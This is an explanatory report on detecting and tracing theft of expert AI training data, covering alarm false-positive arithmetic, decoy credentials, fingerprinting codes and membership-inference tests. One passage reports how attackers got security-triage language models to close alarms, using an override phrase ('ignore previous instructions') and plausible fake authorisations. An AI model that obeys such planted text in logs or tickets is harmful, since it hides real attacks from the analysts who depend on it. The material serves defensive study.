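Suppose a new laptop has a weight of 0.3, an unusual hour 0.3 and heavy reading 0.5. The combined risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.76, which is above the system's threshold of 0.7, although each sign alone is well below it. The system gives less weight to signs that appear often, so a rule that fires 90 times a day counts for a tenth of its original weight. The risk also halves every six hours, which helps a slow thief, but a longer half-life causes more false alarms. When Canale lengthened it from one hour to 24, false alarms rose from 9.7 to 120 a day.

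Matching activity against fixed descriptions of attacks caught 73 percent of the simulated attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. The best combined system, which also traced links between people, machines and programs, caught 71 percent with no more than ten false alarms a day. A real company probably couldn't do much better, because the simulated company had complete logs. The same system's detection rate fell from 97 percent to 30 percent on attack types written after Canale had tuned the rules. On a real set of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found a planted intruder only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day.

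### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when thefts are rare. Suppose a company checks 5,000 accounts once a day with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. It makes 1,825,000 checks a year, and about 1,825 of them produce false alarms. If one theft occurs that year and the system has a 90 percent chance of catching it, the share of alarms that are real is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1,825) = 0.05%,

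or about one in 2,000.

Axelsson made this argument about intrusion alarms in 2000, using the example of a small office with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving ten records. Even if the system recognised every record of an intrusion, a false positive rate of one in 1,000 would mean that only about 2 percent of alarms were real. The rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for two thirds of alarms to be real.

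In the example with 5,000 accounts, there are five false alarms a day, which one person could investigate in an afternoon. But after a year of nothing but false alarms, that person will probably close them without much thought. Axelsson cites research on power stations and factories which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

A system that caught every theft would hardly improve these odds. The company gains far more by reducing false alarms or checking fewer accounts:

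| What the company checks | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 accounts, 0.1% false positive rate | 1,825 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 5,000 accounts, 0.01% false positive rate | 183 | 1 in 200 |
| 200 accounts with the most sensitive access, 0.1% | 73 | 1 in 80 |
| The same 200 accounts, 0.01% | 7 | 1 in 9 |

The table assumes that the system still catches 90 percent of thefts and that the thief uses one of the accounts it checks. In practice, a system with a stricter threshold misses more thefts. But the table shows another benefit of dividing data, since a company that lets only 200 accounts read its best datasets has to watch only those 200 closely.

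How often the system checks also affects the number of false alarms. Ben Salem (2012), in *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, modelled how people search their own computers, on the theory that a thief has to look around for files that the owner could find right away. The model flagged every two-minute period in which a volunteer played the thief, and only 1.1 percent of the periods in which the owner was working. But an eight-hour day contains 240 of these periods, so a typical owner would set off two or three false alarms a day, and a company with 5,000 people would get more than 13,000 a day.

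Investigators can avoid choosing a threshold by ranking all activity and starting at the top. Goldberg, Young and colleagues tested this in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, using the monitored computers of 5,500 employees over 16 months between 2012 and 2014. The records covered logins, emails, file actions, printing and web visits, about 1,000 events per person per working day. A separate team planted 54 cases of wrongdoing without telling the researchers what they were. In October 2012, two of the cases each involved three employees secretly working together. Among that month's roughly 150,000 user-days (a user-day is one person's activity on one day), the best detector ranked a day from one case 13th and a day from the other 17th.

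The ranking was much worse at finding every malicious day. Averaged over 41 of the planted cases, the combined score ranked a malicious day above a random innocent one 87 percent of the time. At that rate, about 19,500 of 150,000 innocent days would, on average, rank above a malicious one. Investigators therefore depend on the thief having at least one very unusual day. Goldberg and colleagues also couldn't measure the true false alarm rate, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were stealing.

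The share of alarms that turn out to be false varies widely in reports from companies. *CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts it at up to nearly 99 percent and industry reports that put it at 40 to 45 percent. Analysts who reviewed alarms from *ADR* (2026), a system that monitors AI agents at a company, judged 34 percent real and 49 percent false. The other 17 percent flagged real but harmless activity, mostly the company's own security tests. The share of real alarms in these reports is much higher than one in 2,000, partly because small incidents are more common than thefts of whole datasets. The most common real finding in *ADR* was an exposed credential.

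### Language models that sort alarms

A company can have a language model read each alarm, check the surrounding records and close the alarms that seem innocent. Canale tested this on a simulation in which the detection system had found 39 attacks. The models removed about 90 percent of the false alarms but also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the attacks, so no analyst would have seen them. In the example with 5,000 accounts, a model with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 1,825 to about 183, but it would also cut the chance of catching the theft from 90 percent to between 50 and 62 percent.

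Thieves can also mislead the model through text they control, such as file names or the reason given for an access request. Crude commands like "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked in Canale's tests. Plausible excuses, such as a ticket number or a claim that engineers had authorised an urgent repair, worked better. An attacker who could see the verdict and try again got 56 percent of the remaining attacks past a small Gemini model within eight attempts. The stronger Gemini 4 let through 17 percent within four attempts.

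The results improved when fixed rules limited which alarms the model could close. The most serious alarms went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 90 percent. This system caught 61 percent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model's decisions caused no missed attacks. In three new simulations, the system caught 57 percent, and the model's decisions caused four missed attacks. On attack types that Canale had not used for tuning, it caught only 17 percent.

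In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,247 alarms and had them search the logs for evidence. Each of five common methods missed at least 40.4 percent of the alarms caused by attacks. The models often treated an empty search as proof that there was no attack, although they might only have searched in the wrong place. Asking a model to check its own answer made the results worse. In one method, the model corrected 16 mistakes but turned 79 correct answers into wrong ones.

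Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a verdict, another runs the searches, a third argues against the verdict, and a fourth judges the dispute and requires stronger evidence to close an alarm than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alarms and passed 18.4 percent of all alarms to analysts. The design is promising, but 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from noisy scanning of a website, and none came from a valid account quietly copying files.

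Language models do better on easier tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 of 100 alarms correctly, but half of the alarms were real, and the test supplied the relevant network records with each one. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), all ten models traced a fictional employee's theft from bulk copying to the archive file. Eight also flagged a colleague whom someone had tricked over the phone, which could put the victim of a theft under suspicion. For now, a language model is more useful for gathering evidence and prioritizing alarms than for closing alarms on valuable data by itself.

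### Decoy records and decoy credentials

A decoy record is a false record or credential that no legitimate work touches, so its use raises an alarm. The company doesn't need to know how anyone normally behaves, because nobody has a reason to open the decoy. Suppose a company's decoys cause four false alarms a year and catch 60 percent of thefts. With one theft a year, the share of real alarms is

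0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 4) = 13%,

or about one in eight. They catch fewer thefts than the behaviour score in the earlier example, but each alarm is about 260 times as likely to be real.

A company can plant decoys in a dataset, such as invented expert tasks that the system never assigns to anyone. An alarm goes off if the storage log shows that someone has read one. The gateway that checks exports can also search outgoing files for text from the decoys. A decoy credential is a working key to an account that contains nothing. When somebody tries it, the cloud provider records the attempt and the company gets an alert, wherever the thief is. Thinkst Canary, which makes such keys for Amazon's cloud, says the alert arrives 2 to 30 minutes later.

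Grafana Labs, a software company, caught an intruder this way in April 2025. The intruder exploited a flaw in an automated job on GitHub and copied the company's stored credentials, some of which were decoys. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the intruder then ran TruffleHog, the secret scanner described earlier, to see which keys worked. TruffleHog tried a decoy key on Amazon's service, which triggered an alert, and staff contained the intrusion within minutes. The intruder had tried to delete the evidence on GitHub, but Grafana Labs puts a separate decoy in each code repository, so the decoy's label showed which repository the key had come from.

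Catching an intruder early doesn't always prevent a theft. In May 2026 Grafana Labs detected another attack, which came through a tampered software package, and began replacing its credentials the same day. Grafana Labs (2026) reports that staff missed one token, which the attackers used to download the company's code. A ransom demand arrived five days after the first detection.

Ben Salem ran two experiments on decoy files. In the first, 52 students in four equal groups each put 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys on their own computers, then used the machines normally for about a week. The groups opened decoys by accident 2, 6, 9 and 24 times, respectively. Some of these accidents probably came from media players that scanned whole folders for new music. In the second experiment, 40 volunteers played thieves looking for financial information on a computer with more than 100,000 files. All of them opened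 a decoy within ten minutes, 17 of them in the first minute. Detection took an average of 3.6 minutes with 10 decoys and 1.2 to 1.6 minutes with 20 or more. The volunteers didn't know that the computer contained decoys, so a suspicious thief might have gone undetected for longer.

The first experiment also suggests that putting decoys on every laptop would cause too many false alarms. Two false alarms a week among 13 people is about eight per person per year, or 40,000 a year in a company of 5,000. To get as few as four, the company has to put decoys where people seldom browse, such as in credential stores, old backups and the central storage for datasets. It should keep them out of public code repositories, where automated scanners constantly try any key they find.

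The number of decoys a dataset needs depends on how much of it a thief takes. If ten decoys are scattered among 10,000 tasks and a thief copies a random share q of the collection, the chance of hitting at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^10.

The chance of setting off the alarm is 94 percent for a thief who copies 2,500 tasks but only 52 percent for one who copies 700, so catching small thefts reliably takes far more decoys. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bank employees who could earn extra by passing loan applicants to an outside lender. When a fifth of the applications were fake, the decoys exposed all the misuse. But filling a fifth of an expert dataset with convincing fakes would be very expensive.

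Routine bulk jobs, such as backups and searches for duplicates, read every file, including the decoys, and would set off the alarm each night. The company can exempt the service accounts that run these jobs, but then a thief who steals one of the accounts' keys can copy everything without setting it off. Exempting each job only at its scheduled time and on its usual machine is safer. The program that assembles a training set also has to leave out the decoys, or the model will learn from their invented answers.

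A careful thief may recognise a decoy and avoid it. *PHANTOM* (2026) warns that decoy keys made from a template often have generic names and settings that don't match the company's real ones. Grafana Labs found that TruffleHog recognises some free decoy keys without trying them, so they raise no alert. Some decoy documents alert their owner when opened, but not if the thief reads them offline. Decoy keys also raise no alert if the thief copies a dataset and never tries the keys in it, so the company also needs alarms on the decoy records themselves.

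Staff who know where the decoys are can avoid them. Grafana Labs advises companies to choose between announcing decoys, which reduces accidents, and keeping them secret, which is better for catching insiders. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that decoys exist and what to do after opening one by accident, but to tell only two or three people where they are.

### How closely to watch staff and contractors

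Records from a worker's computer can reveal things that storage logs miss. Someone who takes screenshots of expert tasks may leave the same storage logs as someone who is diligently reading them. Goldberg and colleagues' test included three planted thefts by screenshot, and their combined score ranked a malicious day above a random innocent one between 81 and 99 percent of the time. Companies are especially tempted to monitor contractors, who work at home on computers the company doesn't manage. Records can also clear an employee whose password was stolen.

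But close monitoring puts many innocent people under suspicion. With a daily false positive rate of 0.1 percent per employee, about 31 percent of employees would set off at least one false alarm in a year. If each alarm led to an interview or a suspended account, the system would damage the company's relations with its staff more than most thefts would. Software on a contractor's own computer may also record private messages or medical information.

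The recordings are another dataset to steal. The Mercor breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD, and the resulting lawsuits allege that the company's monitoring broke privacy and labour laws. Screenshots can also contain the company's own secrets. A program that takes one every minute during a three-hour task makes 180 images, which together may show the whole task. The company then has a second copy of its expert data in a system for monitoring workers, probably with a different access list.

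A company can get much of the benefit of surveillance without recording screens. Its storage system can log what every account reads, no matter who owns the computer, and decoys require no information about people who never access them. If the company needs to model behaviour, it can store counts instead of content. Ben Salem's search model used three measurements and took up about 8 kilobytes per person, while a model based on all the programs a person used took up more than 3 megabytes and raised far more false alarms. The company can also replace employees' names with codes, as in the records Goldberg and colleagues worked with, and require a second person's approval before an investigator learns whose code it is.

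Screen recording is easiest to justify for the few people who can see private test sets, because a thief can photograph or copy a small test in minutes. The company should tell those people about the recording before they accept the work, and delete the recordings after a fixed period unless investigators need them. The period has to be long enough for the recordings to be useful. If the company keeps them for only 30 days, it will have lost the beginning of any theft that takes 122 days to discover. Access logs contain much less private information, so the company can keep them for a year or more, longer than the recordings.

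## Marking each copy to find out who leaked it

Suppose a company has 10,000 expert tasks and pays four suppliers to check them. It sends many of the tasks to two suppliers to compare their judgments. Months later, someone offers the data for sale on a criminal forum and posts 20 tasks as a sample. The company recognises them but finds nothing unusual in its own logs, and every supplier denies having lost anything. The company needs to know whose copy the seller has before it can cut off the right supplier and find out what else the thief could reach there.

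### Working out who probably leaked

Even if every supplier received identical text, the company's delivery records are some evidence, because a supplier can't have leaked a task it never had. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina turned this into a calculation in *Data Leakage Detection* (2011). They start with p, the chance that the thief got an item without any recipient's help, for example by guessing it or finding it elsewhere. They divide the remaining chance, 1 − p, equally among the recipients who held the item. The probability that recipient i leaked at least one item is then

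P(i leaked) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p) ÷ nₜ),

where the product covers every leaked item t that i held, and nₜ is the number of recipients who held it.

Take p = 0.5 and two leaked tasks, one held by suppliers A and B and the other by A alone. Each supplier has a 0.25 chance of being the source of the shared task, and A has a 0.5 chance of being the source of the other. This gives

A: 1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.625

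B: 1 − (1 − 0.25) = 0.25.

The results don't have to add up to 1, because both suppliers may have leaked something, or neither.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina suggest estimating p by experiment. The owner asks someone with roughly the thief's skills to try to find 100 of the items. If they find 90, as might happen with email addresses, p is about 0.9. For unpublished expert tasks, p should be much lower, though not zero, because the person who wrote a task may have kept a copy and the company's own storage may have leaked.

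The formula also assumes that each item leaks independently of the others, which is seldom true of a theft. Suppose the seller posts 20 tasks that A and B both held. With p = 0.5, the formula gives each supplier a 99.7 percent probability of having leaked. But a thief usually copies a whole file from one place. One file stolen from either supplier would explain all 20 tasks, and the records can't show which supplier it came from. The formula is useful for ranking suspects, but when a leak contains many items, its percentages are too high to quote in an accusation.

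The company can make the ranking clearer by planning which tasks each supplier gets. Suppose each of the four suppliers needs 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks. The company can give each supplier 1,000 tasks that no other supplier gets, plus three separate sets of 1,000, each shared with one of the other suppliers. A random sample of 20 tasks from A's copy would then contain about five that only A held and five that B also held. If all four suppliers received the same 4,000 tasks, the delivery records would not help identify who leaked them.

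If B were the source of that sample, the other 15 tasks would have to come from somewhere else. The chance of that is 0.5^15, or one in 33,000, if p is 0.5 and the tasks are independent. The sample is also unlikely to have been stolen from the company's main collection, because the chance that A held all of 20 tasks drawn at random from the full 10,000 is 0.4^20, or about one in 90 million. This argument fails if the seller picked the sample to mislead, or if suppliers need particular tasks and the company can't choose how to divide them.

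### Seeded false records

When the company can't avoid overlap, it can add a few invented records to each supplier's copy, using different ones for each supplier. Nobody can find an invented record elsewhere, so p is close to zero, and if the record leaks, the formula gives a probability close to 1 that the supplier who held it was the source. Sellers of mailing lists have long used this method, adding their own addresses so that they receive a letter every time somebody uses the list. Invented records help identify the source after the data has left, unlike the decoys that raise an alarm when someone opens them.

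If a supplier's copy contains 50 seeded records and the thief releases a random 5 percent of it, the chance that at least one is among them is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^50 = 92%.

A 1 percent sample has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one seed. The 20 tasks in the example are 0.5 percent of a supplier's 4,000, so the chance is 22 percent. Sellers and extortionists tend to publish small samples, so the company may have to obtain more of the stolen data before it finds a seed.

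To plant 50 seeds in each of four suppliers' copies, the company needs 200 false tasks. New ones would cost $102,000 at $510 each, the price of three hours of a physicist's time, and the company would also be paying its suppliers to check them. It can save most of this money by changing the facts in tasks it no longer uses. As with decoys, the company has to keep the seeds out of its own training data. It also has to guard the list of seeds, because a thief who has the list can delete them all.

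Seeding works only for data that a company sends out. A labelling firm whose experts write the tasks, as Mercor's do, would notice additions because it knows what they wrote.

### Fingerprints in tables, images and text

A fingerprint is a mark that differs in each recipient's copy and shows whose copy leaked. The company spreads it through the genuine records, so a small sample may be enough to read it. The company keeps the unmarked original for its own training and sends out only marked copies. Each marked copy has a different hash, so the company has to record every hash for its searches to find stray copies.

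Tables of measurements are the easiest to mark because small errors in them often do no harm. *Attestream* (Oda, 2026) simulated giving a table of 2,000 locations to 50 recipients. In each copy, every point was moved by a random distance, typically about 55 metres, in a pattern unique to that recipient. To trace a leak, the owner checks whose pattern best fits the leaked rows. With 40 leaked rows, this identified the right recipient 97 percent of the time, even when the leaker had added random errors twice as large as the marks. Errors four times as large made the method fail for small leaks, but they also made the locations much less accurate.

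Other tables contain categories, such as occupation or marital status, and careless changes produce absurd records. *NCorr-FP* (Šarčević, Rauber and Mayer, 2025) avoids this by choosing values that occur in similar records. Each recipient has a fingerprint of, say, 128 bits (0s and 1s). For every record, a secret key and the record's identifier determine whether to mark it, which column to change and which bit of the fingerprint to hide there. The program finds a few hundred similar records and picks a value that is common among them to hide one digit, or a rarer value to hide the other. A second secret sequence swaps the two digits at random, so that no recipient gets a worse copy because their fingerprint has more of one digit than the other.

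The owner reads the fingerprint by repeating these steps on the leaked table and checking whether each marked value is common or rare among its neighbours. Each bit of the fingerprint is hidden in many places, and the owner takes the majority reading. Šarčević and colleagues tested this on a census table of about 32,600 people. With half the records marked, they recovered the whole fingerprint after deleting 80 percent of the rows. Models trained on marked data lost at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

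Images can hide much more. JPEG compression treats a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and a program can slightly change the strength of thousands of these patterns without visible effect. Oda changed 4,096 of them by about 10 percent each, again in a different way for each recipient. All 50 copies of a test picture remained traceable after heavy compression, added noise, and shrinking to half size and enlarging back. Oda acknowledges that rotating or cropping the picture is a stronger attack on this kind of mark.

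Random changes would damage a text, so the owner fingerprints each copy by choosing between equivalent wordings. In the sentence "Tenants usually reply within about two weeks," a program can write "usually" or "normally", "reply" or "respond", and "about" or "roughly", which gives eight versions. A long document has enough of these choices to give each recipient a different sequence. If a passage leaks, the owner looks for the recipient whose sequence matches it most closely.

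Suppose the leaked passage contains 40 such choices and the thief has changed a fifth of them. The copy that leaked will match at 32 places on average, and an unrelated copy at about 20. In Oda's simulation with 50 recipients, the closest match was the copy that leaked 94 percent of the time. If an expert task offers ten safe choices, four leaked tasks contain 40, so the 20 tasks in the seller's sample would be more than enough. But finding ten safe choices takes care. A lawyer may not accept "shall" and "must" as equivalent, and a grader that looks for an exact phrase will fail if the phrase changes.

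### When recipients compare copies

A supplier with only one copy can't tell which words are marks. But if two suppliers compare their copies, every difference they find is either a mark or a seeded record. They can then delete the seeded records and mix the wordings until the result matches neither copy. This is called collusion, although a single thief who steals both copies can do the same.

Recipients who collude by combining their copies easily defeat simple fingerprints. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five systems that hide a recipient's number in speech recordings, a kind of data that developers buy to train chatbots to speak. They averaged the sound waves of two marked copies of the same recording. In 87.7 to 99.7 percent of trials, the number read from the averaged copy belonged to neither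 recipient, and the sound was barely worse. The hidden numbers have only 10 or 16 bits. Two 16-bit numbers typically differ in about eight bits, and mixing those eight can produce 256 different numbers, only two of which belong to the colluders.

Longer fingerprints can survive collusion because colluders can detect marks only where their copies differ. The marking assumption, which Boneh and Shaw introduced in the 1990s, is that colluders don't change the places where their copies agree. *The Blob* (2020) states it in terms of symbols: where all colluders received the same symbol, they can output only that symbol.

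Suppose each recipient has L random bits, and c colluders choose at every place between the bits in their copies by drawing lots. An innocent recipient's fingerprint matches the leaked copy at half the places on average. A colluder's matches at a share of

1/2 + 1/(2c),

which is 75 percent for two colluders and 60 percent for five. The colluder's lead over an innocent recipient is therefore L ÷ 2c places. Luck moves an innocent recipient's count up or down by about √L ÷ 2. The lead is √L ÷ c times as large as the luck, so to keep the two equally easy to tell apart, L has to grow with the square of c. Doubling the number of colluders means making the fingerprint four times as long.

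Colluders can do better than drawing lots, though. If three of them choose the bit that only one of them has wherever their copies differ, each will match the leaked copy at half the places, like an innocent recipient. A good code has to catch at least one colluder whatever strategy they use.

Boneh and Shaw designed a code that does this by dividing the places into secret blocks. Each recipient is assigned a pair of blocks whose symbols differ in that recipient's copy but match in everyone else's. If the colluders treated the two blocks differently when making the leaked copy, that recipient almost certainly took part. The code's weakness is that its length grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, according to *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019), so doubling the number of colluders requires 16 times as many marks.

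*Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (Tardos, 2008) reduced this to the square and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor. For each place, the owner secretly picks a probability q, often close to 0 or 1, and gives each recipient a 1 with that probability. Rare symbols count for more as evidence. Suppose q is 0.1 and the leaked copy has a 1. A recipient who also has a 1 gains √(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 3 points, and one who has a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient's average score is zero, because 0.1 × 3 equals 0.9 × ⅓. The owner adds up each recipient's points over all places and accuses only those whose total is too high to be luck. The trick with three colluders no longer works, because using a rare symbol in the leaked copy gives many points to whoever had it.

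Tardos's original code was much longer than necessary. *Asymptotically false-positive-maximizing attack on non-binary Tardos codes* (2011) gives its length as 100 × c² × ln(1/ε), rounding the logarithm up, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent recipient. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that about a fifth of that length is typically enough. *The Blob* gives a later result for U recipients and a total false accusation probability P:

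L ≈ (π² ÷ 2) × c² × ln(U ÷ P).

The table below shows the lengths for 20 recipients and a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly accusing anyone. The last column assumes ten word choices in each task.

| Colluders | Tardos's original length | Later result | Leaked tasks needed for the later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 440 | 44 |
| 5 | 25,000 | 1,220 | 122 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 4,890 | 489 |

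The length of the code depends much less on the number of recipients than on the number of colluders. Going from 20 recipients to 2,000 makes the code less than 50% longer.

Šarčević and colleagues tried Tardos's code on their census table with 20 recipients. With a 256-bit fingerprint, they identified both of two colluders and accused nobody else. With five colluders, they found only 72 to 82 percent of them even with 1,024 bits, and 6 or 7 percent of accusations were false for two of the three ways of merging copies. They accused everyone whose score was more than one standard deviation above the average, and this lenient rule partly explains the false accusations. They report that the highest scorer was always a real colluder, so a company that expects collusion should start with that person and treat the others as leads.

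Colluders may also try to frame someone else. In Liu and colleagues' tests, attackers who knew the numbers hidden in their eight copies tried to mix them to produce the number of a chosen outsider. They succeeded in 92.3 percent of attempts against the weakest system, but they targeted only the ten outsiders who were easiest to imitate. They almost always failed against two other systems. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) describes a similar attack on the account numbers that AI providers can hide in text their models write. It works against some of the five published methods tested.

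Liu and colleagues found that rejecting low-confidence readings is a partial defence. The program that reads a mark also produces a confidence score for each bit, and mixed copies usually score low. With this rule, at most 4.4 percent of attempts to frame an outsider succeeded, and about 95 percent of genuine single copies still passed. The company misses some real matches this way, but a false accusation could lose it a good supplier while the real leak continues.

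### Why rewriting defeats marks in text

The marking assumption is reasonable for a photograph, because changing every part of it enough to destroy hidden marks will usually spoil it. It is a poor assumption for text, because a thief can ask a language model to rewrite every sentence without knowing where the marks are or having a second copy. The marked sentence about tenants might become "Most renters answer in a fortnight or so", which contains neither "usually" nor "normally", so the owner has nothing to compare. Rewriting all 10,000 tasks, which contain about 50 million tokens, is routine work for a model.

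A longer code helps only if some marks survive rewriting. According to *The Blob*, if colluders can erase a share e of the marks they can't see, the code has to be 1 ÷ (1 − e)² times as long. That is four times as long if they erase half of those marks, and 100 times as long if they erase 90 percent. At 90 percent, catching two colluders would take about 20,000 word choices, or 2,000 leaked tasks.

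Published tests subject text fingerprints to weaker attacks than a real thief would use. Oda found that fingerprints survived "paraphrase" of up to 30 percent of the wording choices when half the document had leaked, but the simulation only switched some choices from one permitted wording to the other. No model rewrote any sentences, and Oda names full rewriting as a stronger attack. *TRACE* (2026), which covers marks in the records of AI agents' sessions, notes that paraphrasing removes signals hidden in individual words. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that most research on protecting datasets has focused on images and left text underexplored.

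A company can hide some marks in facts instead of wording. In a medical task where the patient's exact age doesn't matter, one supplier's copy can give it as 43 and another's as 44. An ordinary paraphrase keeps the number. A careful thief can have a model change names and numbers too, but this risks making a task's answer wrong, and a buyer would pay less for training data with wrong answers. An ordinary paraphrase also keeps the invented situation in a seeded false task, so the company can still recognise the task if the situation is unusual enough.

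Many thieves will not rewrite the text they steal, because an extortionist wants the victim to recognise it and a seller who posts a sample wants buyers to believe it is genuine. Fingerprints are therefore most useful against careless thieves and in the first samples they release, before anyone has reworked the text for training. Once a developer has trained a model on the data, the owner may never see the text again, so the owner needs a mark that survives training.

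### What a match proves

A match shows whose copy leaked, but not who took it. If the 20 tasks carry supplier A's fingerprint, a dishonest employee at A may have sold them, or a hacker may have broken into A. The thief may also have taken A's copy from somewhere other than A's computers, just as Cursor's stolen traces came from Cursor's own storage bucket. If Cursor had marked those traces for Fireworks, a match would have led investigators to the key that Fireworks held, but it would have been wrong to conclude that anyone at Fireworks took the files.

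The owner is also a suspect, because it made every marked copy and may still have them. A supplier can argue that the owner's staff leaked the copy, or that the owner added the mark afterwards. Oda's system addresses the second objection by having the recipient sign a hash of its copy on delivery. In a dispute, the owner recreates the full copy, shows that its hash matches the signed one, and then shows that the leaked passage matches only that copy.

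An owner who can recreate a recipient's marked copy can also leak it and frame the recipient, so Oda goes too far in concluding that this is impossible. A company can make its evidence more convincing by deleting each marked copy after delivery, letting only two or three people use the key that creates the marks, and logging every use of that key.

The supplier can continue the search inside its own organisation by giving each worker's account slightly different wording. If workers read the tasks in a remote workspace, the wording can vary on screen, so even a photograph of the screen can be traced to one account. Investigators still have to find out who was using the account, since a thief with a stolen password would see the same marked text as the account's owner.

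## Testing whether a model was trained on stolen data

A buyer can train a model on stolen data and then delete the files, leaving the model as the only evidence. A membership test checks whether a developer used particular data to train a model. Some tests work on ordinary text, while others detect a mark that the owner added to the data before the theft. Most developers whose models the owner might test have never used its data, so the owner has to know how often a test would wrongly indicate that they had.

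### Tests based on a model's loss

Training on a text usually raises the probabilities that a language model gives to its tokens. The model's loss on a text of T tokens measures how badly it predicted them:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T,

where p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. If every token had a probability of 20 percent, the loss is 1.61. If every token had 25 percent, the loss is 1.39.

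The simplest membership test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. This works badly because a text full of common phrases has a low loss even in a model that was not trained on it. Better tests account for how predictable the text is. Some use only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Others subtract the loss of a reference model, a second model that was not trained on the text.

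In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much training on a document once changes a model. They used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer publishes the training data and its order. They collected 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. Then they repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents added. The developer had trained the original model on the same text without those documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

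Training a model once on a new document made each of the document's tokens only about 2 percent more likely than if the document had been left out. When Banaei and colleagues set their main test to flag 1 percent of the documents not used in training, it caught 3.8 percent of those that were used. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source caught 31.4 percent. These tests relied on a better reference model than anyone accusing a rival will have. Tests without a reference model did little better than guessing.

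The same weak signal becomes useful when the owner combines it across many documents. With the near-perfect reference, 13 pairs were enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting training at a false positive rate of 5 percent. With a copy of the model saved before the final stage of pretraining, it took 87 pairs. The test began to catch most documents individually once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. Later training to follow instructions removed only 11 percent of the average effect, so a thief can't count on it to hide the data.

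### Why critics distrust these tests

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang et al., 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate of a loss test on a commercial model. The accuser would have to know what the model's loss on the text would have been if the developer had not trained on it. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the text, preferably many times. An outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the developer's methods, and could rarely afford the computing.

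Accusers look for texts that are comparable to the stolen ones but that the model can't have seen, such as news articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model would predict them less well whether or not it had trained on the older ones. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs that didn't use the model told seen and unseen texts apart better than the published tests did. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off date are more alike. However, developers don't always report that date accurately, and they may have collected a particular newspaper's articles a year before it.

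An author could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the name appears so often in reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias.

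Banaei and colleagues saw a similar effect in their experiment on OLMo. Scientific papers they left out of the training text still became about 4 percent more likely per token, because the model had trained on other papers from the same website. Including a paper itself had a smaller effect, 2 percent. A developer that honestly bought thousands of legal tasks could therefore be wrongly suspected of training on someone else's.

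### Holding back part of the dataset

The critics' objections are weaker for a private dataset than for a novel, because nobody reviews or quotes unpublished expert tasks. The owner can also prepare a fair comparison in advance. Suppose a company with 10,000 tasks picks 1,000 at random, keeps them in a separate compartment and never sends them to a supplier. If the other 9,000 leak, chance alone will have determined which tasks the thief could get. A model trained on neither group should score equally well on both, apart from random variation, even if its developer bought many similar tasks elsewhere.

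The company then compares the average loss of the two groups. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss from task to task, the difference between the averages will vary by luck with a standard deviation of

σ × √(1 ÷ 9,000 + 1 ÷ 1,000) = 0.033σ.

A real difference of 0.1σ would be undetectable in any single task, but across all 10,000 tasks it is three times what chance typically produces. To avoid assuming a particular distribution, the company can also reshuffle the tasks into random groups many thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large.

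Reserving tasks at random meets the critics' main condition, a random choice that the model's training could not have influenced. But suppliers can't help check the reserved tasks, and the comparison fails if the thief takes those too. The company also has to reserve the tasks before the theft. If it asks the same experts for 1,000 new tasks afterwards, those may differ from the stolen ones in subject or style, which could explain any difference in the model's results. The company also needs the probability that the suspect model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal.

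### From canary strings to watermarks

A canary string is a random sequence of characters that an owner puts into a dataset so that it can later test whether a model has learned it. Suppose the owner draws one of N possible strings at random. If the model never trained on the data, the real string is no more likely than any other to have one of the k lowest losses, so the false positive rate is at most

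k ÷ N.

Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion such numbers. If a model was not trained on an article, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the article's number is among the 1,000 with the lowest loss.

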